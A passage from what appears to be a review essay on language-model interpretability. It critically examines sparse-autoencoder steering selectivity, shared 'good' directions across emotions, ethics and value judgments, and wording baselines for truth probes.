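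where both sums run over the values j of other concepts. Selectivity is high if the science feature moves science and little else. Independence is high if science responds to its own feature and to few others. Rival values of the same concept don't count, since more science has to mean less news or fantasy.

The table gives the average over values, with the highest score in brackets, for autoencoders trained on sentences with a correlation of 0.1:

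| Model | Autoencoder | Independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | ReLU | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.30 (0.89) |
| Pythia-70M | Top-K | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.27 (0.74) |
| Pythia-70M | Sparse shift | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.33 (0.85) |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.21 (0.47) | 0.25 (1.16) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-K | 0.21 (0.75) | 0.25 (1.21) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Sparse shift | 0.22 (0.29) | 0.30 (0.75) |

A score of 0.30 means that the typical feature affects its own concept more than the average unrelated value, but still has large side effects. The science feature, for example, has seven unrelated values to disturb: three for sentiment, two for voice and two for tense. If it moved each of them as much as science, its selectivity would be 1/7, or 0.14. At 0.30, it moves the average unrelated value about 48% as much as science. For voice and tense features, which have nine unrelated values each, the figure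 is 37%. These ratios somewhat overstate the side effects, because a shift from active to passive counts twice, once for each value.

Correlated training data was not the main cause of steering's side effects. Autoencoders trained at a correlation of 0.9 had average selectivities between 0.25 and 0.62, no worse overall than those trained at 0.1. The sparse shift autoencoder for Pythia-70M had the highest average, 0.62, up from 0.33 at the lower correlation. Balancing the training data removed false transfer in the worked example, but here steering had side effects even with nearly balanced training data.

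A chance score in a transfer matrix therefore does not guarantee that an intervention will be selective, particularly when the score follows automatically from near-perfect accuracy. In these same models, every probe had scored at chance on the other concepts, which might have led a researcher to conclude that sentiment could be changed without affecting tense or voice. Correlational measures do sometimes give useful warning, as the angles between concept axes did in the persona experiments.

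### Whether the choice of feature or the measuring probes explain the side effects

To reduce the risk of steering the wrong features, Mueller and colleagues chose the features scored in the table by gradient attribution, which estimates how much a final-layer probe's score would change if a feature were set to zero. They picked the feature with the largest average effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect what the model writes, and finds that input features are relatively ineffective for steering even when they look relevant.

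A later version of the paper instead steers the features that correlated best with the labels and moves gradient attribution to an appendix. The general pattern was the same. Gradient attribution found features with much stronger effects but slightly lower selectivity, probably because it selects features for a large effect on the target, whether or not they also affect something else.

Other studies confirm that a feature's statistical association with a concept is a poor predictor of its effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected the features with the largest regression coefficients for each task and steered them by small amounts. The median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effect, depending on the model, and 21% to 50% of the effects had the opposite sign. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature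 Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features improves steering. This fits the low completeness scores, because if ten features share a concept, steering one of them is a poor way to control it.

The measuring probes are a more serious concern. Mueller and colleagues argue that the side effects are unlikely to come from the final-layer probes, because those probes pass the cross-concept test. But they pass it on ordinary sentences, and steering a feature to five times its highest training activation can push the model into a state that no sentence in the dataset produces. A sentiment probe that ignores tense in ordinary activations may respond to steered ones for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Some of the measured side effects could then be probe errors, with no corresponding change in what the model writes.

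The paper's few examples of generated text show that steering changes the output. Gemma-2-2B continued "Once upon a time" with an anecdote about a box of pencils. With the science feature active, it instead wrote about a girl with a congenital heart condition. These examples are too few to show how often sentiment, voice or tense changed along with the subject. Counting those changes in a large sample of steered text would test this directly.

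### Why effects that add up can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They predicted the change in each value by adding the changes from steering each feature alone, and the predictions matched the measured changes almost exactly. For science and positive sentiment, the predictions explained 93% to 100% of the variation in both models, for autoencoders trained at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

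One might expect features with such tidy effects to control separate concepts. A constructed example shows why they needn't:

| Steered feature | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +3 | +1 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.5 | +2 |
| Both | +3.5 | +3 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, even though each feature affects both concepts. Additivity means only that one feature's effect doesn't depend on whether the other is active, so either feature can affect any number of concepts.

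The researchers call additive features disjoint and interpret the result as a sign that each feature operates on a separate subspace. That interpretation goes further than the evidence. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a first-order approximation that makes the reason clear. If d is the direction of a feature, α the steering strength and g the sensitivity of some later measurement to each entry of the activation, then

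change in the measurement ≈ α g·d

For two features the change is α g·(d₁ + d₂), which equals the sum of the separate changes whatever the angle between d₁ and d₂. Additivity is therefore evidence that the rest of the model responds roughly linearly to steering, but not about the angle between the features. The approximation is meant for small changes, so it is a little surprising that additivity held at five times the highest activation. This may be partly because a steering vector added in the middle of the model persists to the end, where a linear probe reads it.

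The formula also explains side effects. A feature has no effect on tense only if g·d is zero for tense. An autoencoder's training objective does nothing to ensure this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and does not involve the later layers.

### From generated sentences to probes on real text

All these steering results concern autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues used probes to choose features and measure the effects of steering, but never steered along a probe direction, so they didn't test whether doing so for sentiment would also change tense or voice. Earlier benchmarks that they cite found that simpler methods, such as probes and differences of means, generally worked better than autoencoders. Steering along one of those directions might have smaller side effects, and comparing the methods on the same sentences would test this. Steering along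 truth directions raises the same question about side effects, and truth is harder to label.

The generated sentences make the probes' task easy. Positive sentences contain phrases such as "with remarkable success" and negative ones "to widespread criticism", and the training and test sentences draw on the same word lists. A probe could reach near-perfect accuracy by recognising this vocabulary and still miss sentiment expressed in other words. The grammar also produces sentences that nobody would write, such as one where a discredited theory rejects some evidence. Sentiment in real reviews depends much more on context, and it may overlap with the subject in ways the grammar leaves out, because it was designed to vary the two independently.

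Both models are small by current standards, and Pythia-70M can barely produce coherent text. Without steering, it completed one prompt by repeating "the one who is" until the text ended. The features in Gemma-2-2B, the larger model, appeared less independent than those in Pythia-70M, but two models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

Duan found unstable effects and side effects in a larger model as well. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded how many later features changed. Some properties of a feature, such as how crowded its neighbourhood of similar directions is, predicted its side effects before any steering, though the best predictor differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that the method ranked as clean disturbed fewer others on new text, but their effects were no more consistent from one text to the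 next. Duan measured these disturbances in autoencoder features without concept labels, so the results don't show whether steering sentiment in a larger model would also change the subject or the tense.

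## Emotions, ethical theories and kinds of good tested against one another

People use the word "good" for a pleasant feeling, a kind act, a correct sentence and a valuable watch. A language model might represent each kind of good separately, or it might represent all of them partly along one good–bad direction. In the second case, a probe for one kind would also work to some extent on the others. Truth probes could pick up the same direction, since being correct is one way for a statement to be good. Of four studies from 2026 that provide evidence on this question, two report transfer matrices, one compares the angles between probe directions, and one tests whether changing a model's activations changes its judgments.

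### Twenty concepts and their stories

Psychologists call the pleasantness of a feeling its valence. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a valence direction in a language model to compare with recordings of brain activity. They wrote nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral, and had a model write 50 paraphrases of each. They ran the paraphrases through Qwen3-4B, averaged the activations for each story, and took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence direction. It ranked favourable film-review sentences above unfavourable ones with an AUROC of 0.83, although they had used no labelled reviews to find it.

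Radwan and colleagues then repeated the procedure for 20 other concepts, including fear, envy, sarcasm, urgency and complexity. For each concept they prepared texts from two opposite poles, and scored every direction on every pair of poles. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.97 on their own concepts and 0.83 on other concepts. They conclude that the directions are specific to their concepts and that the procedure doesn't just find the same emotional axis each time.

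The gap between 0.97 and 0.83 does suggest that the directions differ, but 0.83 is a long way from independence. Converted to the signal-to-noise ratio d, the two averages are 2.66 and 1.35, so the typical direction separates another concept's texts about half as well as that concept's own direction does. Directions with a cosine of 0.5 would produce roughly this result. (The estimate is rough because it starts from averages.)

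The scoring method raises the off-diagonal average somewhat. Each cell contains the AUROC for the better orientation of the direction, which turns 0.2 into 0.8. No score can fall below 0.5, and even unrelated directions average more than that. How much more depends on the number of dimensions they are spread over. For directions that point at random, with enough signal to score 0.97 on their own concepts, the average would be:

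| Number of dimensions | Average score on other concepts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.56 |

The 20 directions could reach 0.83 by chance only if they lay in a space of two or three dimensions. More likely, many of them share a component.

Choosing the better orientation also records 0.1 and 0.9 as the same score, so the matrix can't show whether the pleasant poles all fall on the same side of a direction. That is the most important information here, because if the model had a general good–bad direction, the pleasant poles should all fall on the same side of it.

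The texts may cause much of the overlap. The first principal component is computed without labels and captures whichever difference among the stories is largest, just as it captured "Banana" and "Shed" in the film-review experiments. In the fear story someone hears footsteps on a dark street, and in the joy story someone receives an acceptance letter, so the two differ in setting and danger as well as in emotion. Radwan and colleagues describe the stories for the other concepts only briefly. If the urgent stories were about emergencies and the others about quiet afternoons, the urgency direction would largely be a pleasantness direction, and it would transfer to fear and shame regardless of how the model represents urgency.

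The scores for different test concepts fit this suspicion. Directions for other concepts separated the urgency texts with an average AUROC of 0.97, as high as the average for directions tested on their own concept, but averaged only 0.65 on the specificity texts. The two urgency poles probably differ in many ways, so almost any direction can separate them.

Results on real text were weaker. A toxicity direction built with the same procedure scored 0.59 on real online comments. A combination of the politeness and happiness directions sorted texts into four groups with 79% accuracy when the texts were generated, but with 42% to 47% accuracy when they were real. Guessing would give 25%.

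Two further results count against a single direction. The happiness direction scored 0.79 on politeness. After the researchers subtracted the politeness direction from it, that score fell to 0.56, while its score on happiness rose from 0.91 to 0.99. They also removed the valence direction from the activations of film-review sentences and trained a new sentiment probe on what remained. Its AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.909 before the removal. Even if many concepts share the valence direction, a probe can detect sentiment almost equally well from other directions in the model.

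### Five ethical theories, five kinds of question

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether models distinguish between ethical theories or only between acceptable and unacceptable. They tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on ETHICS, a benchmark with a separate dataset for each of five theories. Each dataset has its own kind of question, and a probe that detects only good and bad content could answer some of them but not others:

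| Theory | Question in the prompt | Would good or bad content predict the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology (duties and rules) | Should this scenario occur? | Largely |
| Utilitarianism (consequences) | Which of two scenarios is preferable? | No, because the better one comes first or second at random |
| Virtue (character) | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? | No, because "cruel" can be the right trait |
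| Justice (fairness) | Is this scenario just? | Largely |
| Commonsense (intuition) | Is this morally acceptable? | Largely |

The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on all five, using the last token of the prompt at a layer 65% of the way through the model. They present the 5×5 matrices as heat maps and give these accuracies for Llama-3.3-70B in the text:

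| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Virtue | 0.95 |
| Utilitarianism | Utilitarianism | 0.84 |
| Deontology | Virtue | 0.67 |
| Commonsense | Justice | 0.51 |

The first two come from the same model's layer-by-layer results. Xu and colleagues argue that transfer would be uniform if the models used a single good–bad dimension. Some transfers succeed and others fail, and transfer from one concept to another often differs from transfer in the reverse direction, so they conclude that the models have not reduced ethics to one dimension.

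Two of the five labels, virtue and utilitarian, don't measure goodness. A perfect detector of good content would score at chance on those datasets, so failed transfer to them is no evidence against a good–bad dimension. In both Qwen models and in Mistral-7B, virtue was the theory most isolated from the rest, as we would expect from what its labels mean.

Transfer from commonsense to justice is a fairer test, since both labels depend largely on whether the content is good or bad. But accuracy also depends on the threshold, and one dimension is enough to produce uneven accuracies. Suppose a model represented nothing but goodness, as a single number with noise of variance 1. Acceptable deontology texts average +4 and unacceptable ones −4. The justice texts describe milder cases, and their question format shifts every activation upwards, so the just ones average +3 and the unjust ones +1. The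 accuracies would be:

| Probe trained on | Tested on deontology | Tested on justice |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Above 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Justice | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The deontology probe has its threshold at 0 and classifies most unjust scenarios as good. The justice probe has its threshold at 2, which also works for deontology. Transfer is almost perfect in one direction and poor in the other, yet both probes read exactly the same number. AUROC would reveal this, because the two probes would have identical scores on each dataset, 0.92 on justice and above 0.99 on deontology. (Even AUROC can differ between directions when one concept has a stronger signal, as in the worked example.)

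The same shift could explain the confident errors. Xu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy, and found values above 0.4 in transfer. For a probe that is right half the time, a gap of 0.4 means an average confidence of about 90%. They take this high confidence as a sign that the theories share features in the model. In the constructed example, though, the deontology probe gives a typical unjust scenario a 99.97% probability of being good. Logistic regression becomes more confident the further an activation lies from its threshold, even if the training data contained nothing similar.

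The paper also reports tests that the researchers ran after submitting it. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original wording. The probes therefore relied partly on vocabulary and phrasing specific to each dataset. Steering a model along the probe directions changed how often it chose answer A over answer B but didn't make its ethical judgments more accurate. The probes may have been detecting which letter the model was about to choose, especially since the paper describes randomising the order of the options only for utilitarianism.

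Xu and colleagues argue that the asymmetric transfer result holds despite these findings, partly because probes that had learned generic surface features would transfer uniformly. But the results on the reworded scenarios suggest that the probes learned surface features specific to each dataset, which would make transfer uneven. For instance, a probe that had learned the wording of the commonsense questions would score at chance on the justice questions but might still do fairly well on any dataset with similar phrasing.

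One of their own results even suggests that Llama-3.3-70B comes close to representing both theories on a single dimension. They computed a conflict score for each scenario, which is high when the deontology and utilitarian probes confidently disagree. The score was zero for nearly half the scenarios, and the researchers suggest that the two theories may partly merge into an acceptable/unacceptable distinction in this model. Across three models, the score correlated at 0.29 to 0.36 with how much the model's answers varied when it answered the same question ten times. The researchers acknowledge that harder questions could produce both the disagreement and the variation.

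Differences between models are also hard to interpret. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the commonsense probe failed on every other theory, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Chinese philosophical traditions. But the Qwen models, which also come from a Chinese company, show a different pattern.

### Six moral foundations and a shared set of neutral texts

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, holds that people's moral judgments draw on six basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each concern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 32 training pairs for each probe, each pair containing a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

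Each of these probes separates sentences about one moral concern, such as care or harm, from sentences with no moral content, so a rescue and an assault should both score high even though one is good and the other bad. If the six directions are similar, the model may have a direction for moral content in general, but not necessarily one for moral goodness. The individual similarities support this distinction. For example, at layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, the liberty and authority directions have a cosine of 0.32, one of the highest of the 15 pairs. The two values often conflict in politics, but sentences about either tend to involve power and obedience.

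The mean cosine across the 15 pairs is 0.262, an angle of 75 degrees. If every pair had this cosine, a component common to all six directions would account for 26% of each direction's squared length, and the other 74% would be specific to that direction. The directions are far from being either identical or independent, a pattern Reblitz-Richardson calls integration. The pattern also appears in a larger OLMo model and in a model with a different architecture, where the mean cosines fall between 0.19 and 0.29 at every layer.

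The moral probes all contrast marked content with neutral content, and this alone could make their directions similar. For comparison with their mean cosine of 0.262, the study trained six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, each with its own matched neutral sentences. The mean cosine among these was 0.013. The difference between the two averages, about 0.22 when estimated from resampled training pairs, is a better summary than their ratio of about twenty, which is not very informative because the denominator is so close to zero.

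The matching of neutral texts turns out to be essential. When Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes against one shared set of 40 neutral statements, their mean cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral value, although the concepts had little to do with one another. Some algebra shows how this can happen. The difference-of-means direction for concept i is

wᵢ = aᵢ − b

where aᵢ is the mean activation of the concept's texts and b is the mean of the shared neutral texts, both measured from some common centre. Every direction contains the same −b. Let three of these vectors be at right angles and have length 1:

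a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), b = (0, 0, 1)

The two directions are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5, even though the concepts' own vectors are at right angles. If each concept has its own neutral texts, with unrelated means, the cosine is 0.

Using the same neutral texts for every concept also distorts transfer matrices. In this example, with noise of variance 1, each probe scores 0.84 at separating its own concept from the neutral texts and 0.69 at separating the other concept from them. The transfer comes entirely from recognising the neutral texts. Testing probes for anger, fear and shame against one collection of neutral sentences would raise every off-diagonal score.

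The problem affects one of the study's own replications. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the moral directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested on people, five for each foundation. The mean cosine was between 0.42 and 0.62, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high values to the small number of vignettes and treats the positive sign as confirmation. But a positive cosine is weak evidence here, because the replication compared every foundation with one shared neutral baseline, the design that had produced 0.53 for unrelated concepts.

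The replication also compared directions for the same foundation across the two datasets and found cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Within the original dataset, directions for different foundations, computed by the same method, had a mean cosine of 0.41. The "care" direction from that dataset thus resembled the dataset's other directions more than it resembled the "care" direction from the vignettes. Much of what the directions have in common may therefore be a feature of the dataset.

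The study left out one control, which the paper acknowledges: a set of non-moral emotional texts with matched neutral ones. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and their neutral counterparts are not, so the common component could be emotional charge. The non-moral set includes sentiment, but only as one of six concepts. Sentiment may well have little in common with tense or number, so a low average similarity across the set doesn't show how similar six emotionally charged concepts would be. The paper claims only that the common component is specific to morality relative to the set it tested. An easy first check would be to calculate the cosines between the six moral directions and the sentiment direction from the non-moral set.

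Reblitz-Richardson also found direct evidence of the threshold problem in moral probes. When probes trained on short declarative sentences were tested on small stories about dilemmas, those for authority and loyalty classified the stories with close to chance accuracy. But the same directions scored the moral story higher than its neutral counterpart in over 95% of pairs. The ranking therefore transferred without the threshold, as in the constructed example for deontology and justice. For the same reason, probes with low accuracies in Xu and colleagues' matrices may still rank examples well.

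### Moral content in judgments of grammar and price

The three studies above rely mainly on reading activations. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) starts from behaviour and tests whether a model's rating of one kind of good depends on another kind that should be irrelevant.

They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medication, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Morality and grammar therefore vary independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 used the same actions but added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, the nurse wears a watch that ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe.

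In separate surveys, people rated the first set for morality and for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, with about 41 ratings per sentence. The two sets of average ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). The researchers then gave the same tasks to more than two dozen models, with an added task of rating the value of the objects. Some of the correlations were:

| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Value ratings with actual price | Value ratings with human moral ratings |
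|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The effect can be very large. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of an object's value followed the morality of the action far more closely than the object's price on a logarithmic scale. In its grammar ratings, the correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" averaged −3.77. A sentence about giving retirement money to clean-water projects averaged 9.29, even though it contained "saving" for "savings", which the study lists as an error.

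The influence went only from morality to grammar and price. The models' moral ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.91 to 0.99 and were almost unrelated to grammar and price. This could mean that models judge correctness and price partly by a general sense of good and bad that mainly reflects morality. The asymmetry could also come from signal strength, because the actions range from saving a child to planning a massacre, while the grammatical differences are as small as a missing plural. If the directions overlap, the stronger signal will distort readings of the weaker one much more than the weaker signal distorts readings of the stronger.

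Immoral acts and ungrammatical sentences are both rare, so Cho and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to unusual text. They selected a subset of sentences whose predictability for Qwen2.5 7B was about the same at each level of grammar, and the model's moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40. Rarity therefore explains at most a small part of the effect.

The comparison with people covers only grammar. No people rated the objects' value, so the researchers compared the models' ratings with retail prices. People might also rate a watch lower when it appears next to a crime, and a survey would show how much of the models' error people share.

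The effect also varies a lot between models. The larger proprietary models showed little or no influence of morality on grammar, as did Qwen3 32B (0.04). Among the models tested, the number of parameters was almost unrelated to the size of the effect. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, also had correlated activations, so the overlap doesn't require feedback from human raters.

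### Overlap inside the model

Cho and colleagues looked for the overlap inside nine open models by calculating three difference-of-means directions. The moral direction contrasted 48 good actions with 48 bad ones, and the others contrasted correct with incorrect sentences and expensive with cheap objects. They projected their test sentences onto these directions and correlated the results. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and grammar projections peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which sentences counted as positive for grammar. If the appendix is right, the positive correlation would mean that the model represented morally good sentences as less grammatical.

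The results for price do not fit a fixed good–bad direction. The correlation between the moral and economic projections was 0.37 at layer 9 of the same model and −0.80 at layer 17. It also reversed in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.25 to −0.47, and in Mistral Small 24B, from 0.33 to −0.56. In the models' ratings, moral goodness and high price were positively correlated, as in the early layers but not the middle ones. A transfer matrix from layer 17 would therefore have predicted the wrong sign for the ratings, and one that scores each probe in whichever orientation works better, as Radwan and colleagues' matrix does, would not have shown a sign.

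### Flipping the moral direction

The intervention addressed the question that projections can't answer, which is whether the overlap has any effect on the model's judgments. Directional ablation removes from each activation whatever lies along a direction v of length 1:

new activation = activation − (activation·v) v

Cho and colleagues tried this first, but it didn't reliably change the models' moral ratings. They then subtracted twice as much:

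new activation = activation − 2(activation·v) v

This reverses the sign of the moral component without changing its size, so a good action looks bad along v. They made the change at every position in the text, one layer at a time.

In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, flipping the moral direction lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also raised the correlation between the model's value ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and moved its grammar ratings closer to human ones at some middle layers. The main text shows the grammar improvement only as a curve, without a number. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. The researchers report similar results for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B.

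They describe the result as removing moral information that interfered with the other judgments. But a flip doesn't remove anything, and on the simplest account it shouldn't have helped. Suppose a model's value rating is the object's price plus twice the morality of the action, with price and morality independent and equally variable. The correlation between rating and price is then:

| Share of the moral influence that runs along v | No intervention | Removed | Flipped |
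|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The improvement that Cho and colleagues found suggests that v carries only part of the moral influence on the ratings. If v carried all of it, the flip would make bad actions raise the rating by as much as good ones did before. If v carried half, the flipped half would cancel the rest. This explanation also fits the weak effect of ordinary ablation and the correlation of 0.68 that the moral ratings still had with human ones after the flip. Real models are not linear, and other explanations are possible, but "repaired" describes the outcome better than the mechanism.

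The figure of 0.55 comes from the best layer, which makes it somewhat optimistic. Flipping can also push activations into states that ordinary text never produces. Flipping random directions in the same way would show how much of the improvement depends on the moral direction. Reblitz-Richardson also removed moral directions from a model and found that each removal mainly affected texts about the corresponding moral foundation, but treats the result as preliminary because the experiment had no random-direction control.

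It is also unclear whether v represents morality or pleasantness. The good actions used to define it are heroic and the bad ones are catastrophic, such as releasing a virus against an ethnic group, so the two sets differ in pleasantness as much as in morality. The control tasks involve size, temperature and wetness, which are not pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, so they don't rule out pleasantness. A better test would use sentences about a flood or a sunny day, in which nobody does anything right or wrong. If flipping v also corrected grammar ratings for those sentences, the interference would come from a more general good–bad direction.

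Even so, the intervention shows that at least part of the overlap affects what the model does, which the transfer matrices could not show. Changing the activations along the moral direction improved the price estimates. The improvement also shows that Qwen2.5 7B had more information about prices than its ratings reflected. Probe scores could have detected that information, but not that moral content was keeping it out of the model's answers.

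## How much of a truth probe's success the wording explains

Several of the probes for emotions and values may have learned the vocabulary of their datasets, and truth probes may have done the same. A researcher can test this by training a second classifier on the same labels, using the text of each statement instead of the model's activations. The second classifier's score is the wording floor. If the probe scores no higher than this floor, its score is little evidence that the model represents truth.

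### Statements about cities, words and numbers

The best-known datasets for truth probes come from Marks and Tegmark, who wanted statements that are simple, uncontroversial and easy for a model to judge. Most of the sets follow a single template:

| Dataset | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (False) | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (False) | 354 |
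| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (False) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. (True) | 1,980 |
| Negated cities | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (True) | 1,496 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (True) | 354 |
| "Likely" | Text that stops after a probable or an improbable word | 10,000 |

Marks and Tegmark built the cities set so that no single word would reveal whether a statement was true. Every city appears in one true statement and one false one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. For the translation set, they paired half of the Spanish words with random incorrect English words from the same list, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted the ambiguous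 cases by hand.

They also joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". An "and" claim is true only if both parts are, so they made each part true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, to make half of these claims true. Three more test sets, adapted from other researchers' work, contain messier claims such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

In the first version of the study, from October 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons alone and tested them on translations. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy was at least 92% with all three fitting methods. They also considered a rival hypothesis, that the model has no truth direction and only represents features such as the size of a number or the association between a city and its country, each of which correlates with truth in some datasets. They thought this unlikely, because a single such feature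 would have to correlate with truth in all of the datasets.

### True statements and probable text

In many datasets, language models assign higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. In Marks and Tegmark's dataset of translations, the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to a statement has a correlation of 0.95 with its truth. In the negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, because "does not mean" usually makes the statement with the correct translation false. For number comparisons, the correlation is close to zero. The original LLaMA-13B assigned a higher probability to "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true version, which ends in "sixty-four".

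The "likely" dataset separates probability from truth. LLaMA-13B generated passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. The passages are not factual claims, so a probe trained to distinguish the two endings can learn about probability but not truth. These probes did well on translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, and worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements must therefore detect something besides probability.

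A weakness of the control is that most of its passages break off mid-sentence. A probe trained on them uses the model's activations at the surprising word, whereas the truth probes use those at the full stop after a complete statement. A direction for surprising words may differ from the direction for implausible claims, if there is one.

Interventions gave a less clear result than classification. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations while Llama 2 judged translations. They measured the effect on a scale from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The difference-of-means direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. The direction from "likely" scored 0.70 and 0.68, even though it classifies statements poorly. It was much weaker at making true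 statements look false (0.54 and 0.27, against 0.97 and 0.95). Marks and Tegmark suggest that, on translations, making a statement seem more probable may have nearly the same effect as making it seem true, but they leave the question open.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In October 2026, Garg proposed reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that some restricted information allows, such as the wording of a statement. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

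U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 1, a probe with an accuracy of 0.90 closes 80% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.50, but only a third if the floor is 0.85.

For truth, Garg calculated the floor from single words, pairs of adjacent words and strings of two to four characters. Garg tried several classifiers, including a linear one and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and used the one that did best on held-out training data to set the floor. This information is restricted even though the text of a statement determines whether it is true, because a classifier with no prior knowledge can't learn where Baghdad is from a thousand statements about other cities. The floor measures what can be learned from the labelled examples alone, and the headroom is what the model's own knowledge and computation add.

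The ceiling for truth can't be estimated this way, so Garg sets it to 1. This can only make a positive U too low, while a text classifier that misses a usable cue makes U too high, so the figures are approximate.

On the cities set, the floor was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.52, so the precautions against telltale words worked. The floor was 0.65 for translations, with a wide interval from 0.52 to 0.76 because the dataset is small. It was 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A probe trained and tested on either number set can hardly beat these floors, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from a perfect score there.

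The number sets are easy because a classifier can solve them by adding up weights for words. It might give "ninety" a weight of +4 and the pair "than ninety" a weight of −8. Ninety then adds 4 to the score when it comes first and subtracts 4 when it comes second. If smaller numbers get smaller weights, the score is high whenever the first number is larger. The sets use only 45 numbers, and their 1,980 statements are all the possible ordered pairs, so the training data has plenty of examples for learning each weight.

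Garg ran the same test on other well-known probes. Published probes for Llama 2 70B predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.61 from the spelling of the names alone. Within New York City, the probe reaches 0.36 and spelling reaches 0.33, perhaps because many of the names contain a borough or a number. Probes for a chatbot user's age reach an accuracy of 0.98, and so does a text classifier. The conversations in that study came from models playing users of a given age, so the text contained many clues to age. Garg points out that this result can't show whether the model represents the user's age, because the classifier's accuracy leaves almost no room for the probe to do better.

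The floor also depends on what the researcher counts as restricted information. For a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, a linear probe predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.74. A baseline given only the square's position and the move number scored 0.62, so the probe closed about a third of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. A baseline that was also given who had placed a disc there, but not any later flips, scored 0.80, higher than the probe. A probe that scores below the floor could still use information that the baseline lacks. To check, Garg trained a classifier on the baseline features and the activations together. When the labels were black, white and empty, the activations added nothing. When the labels instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's, they added 0.18.

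### When a learned cue reverses

A floor within one dataset says little about transfer, because a cue that works for number comparisons may be useless for translations. For a transfer score, the right comparison is a transfer floor: a text classifier trained on the same source as the probe and scored, unchanged, on the same target. Garg calculated four of these and set them against the published accuracies of difference-of-means probes:

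| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, Llama 2 13B | Probe, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
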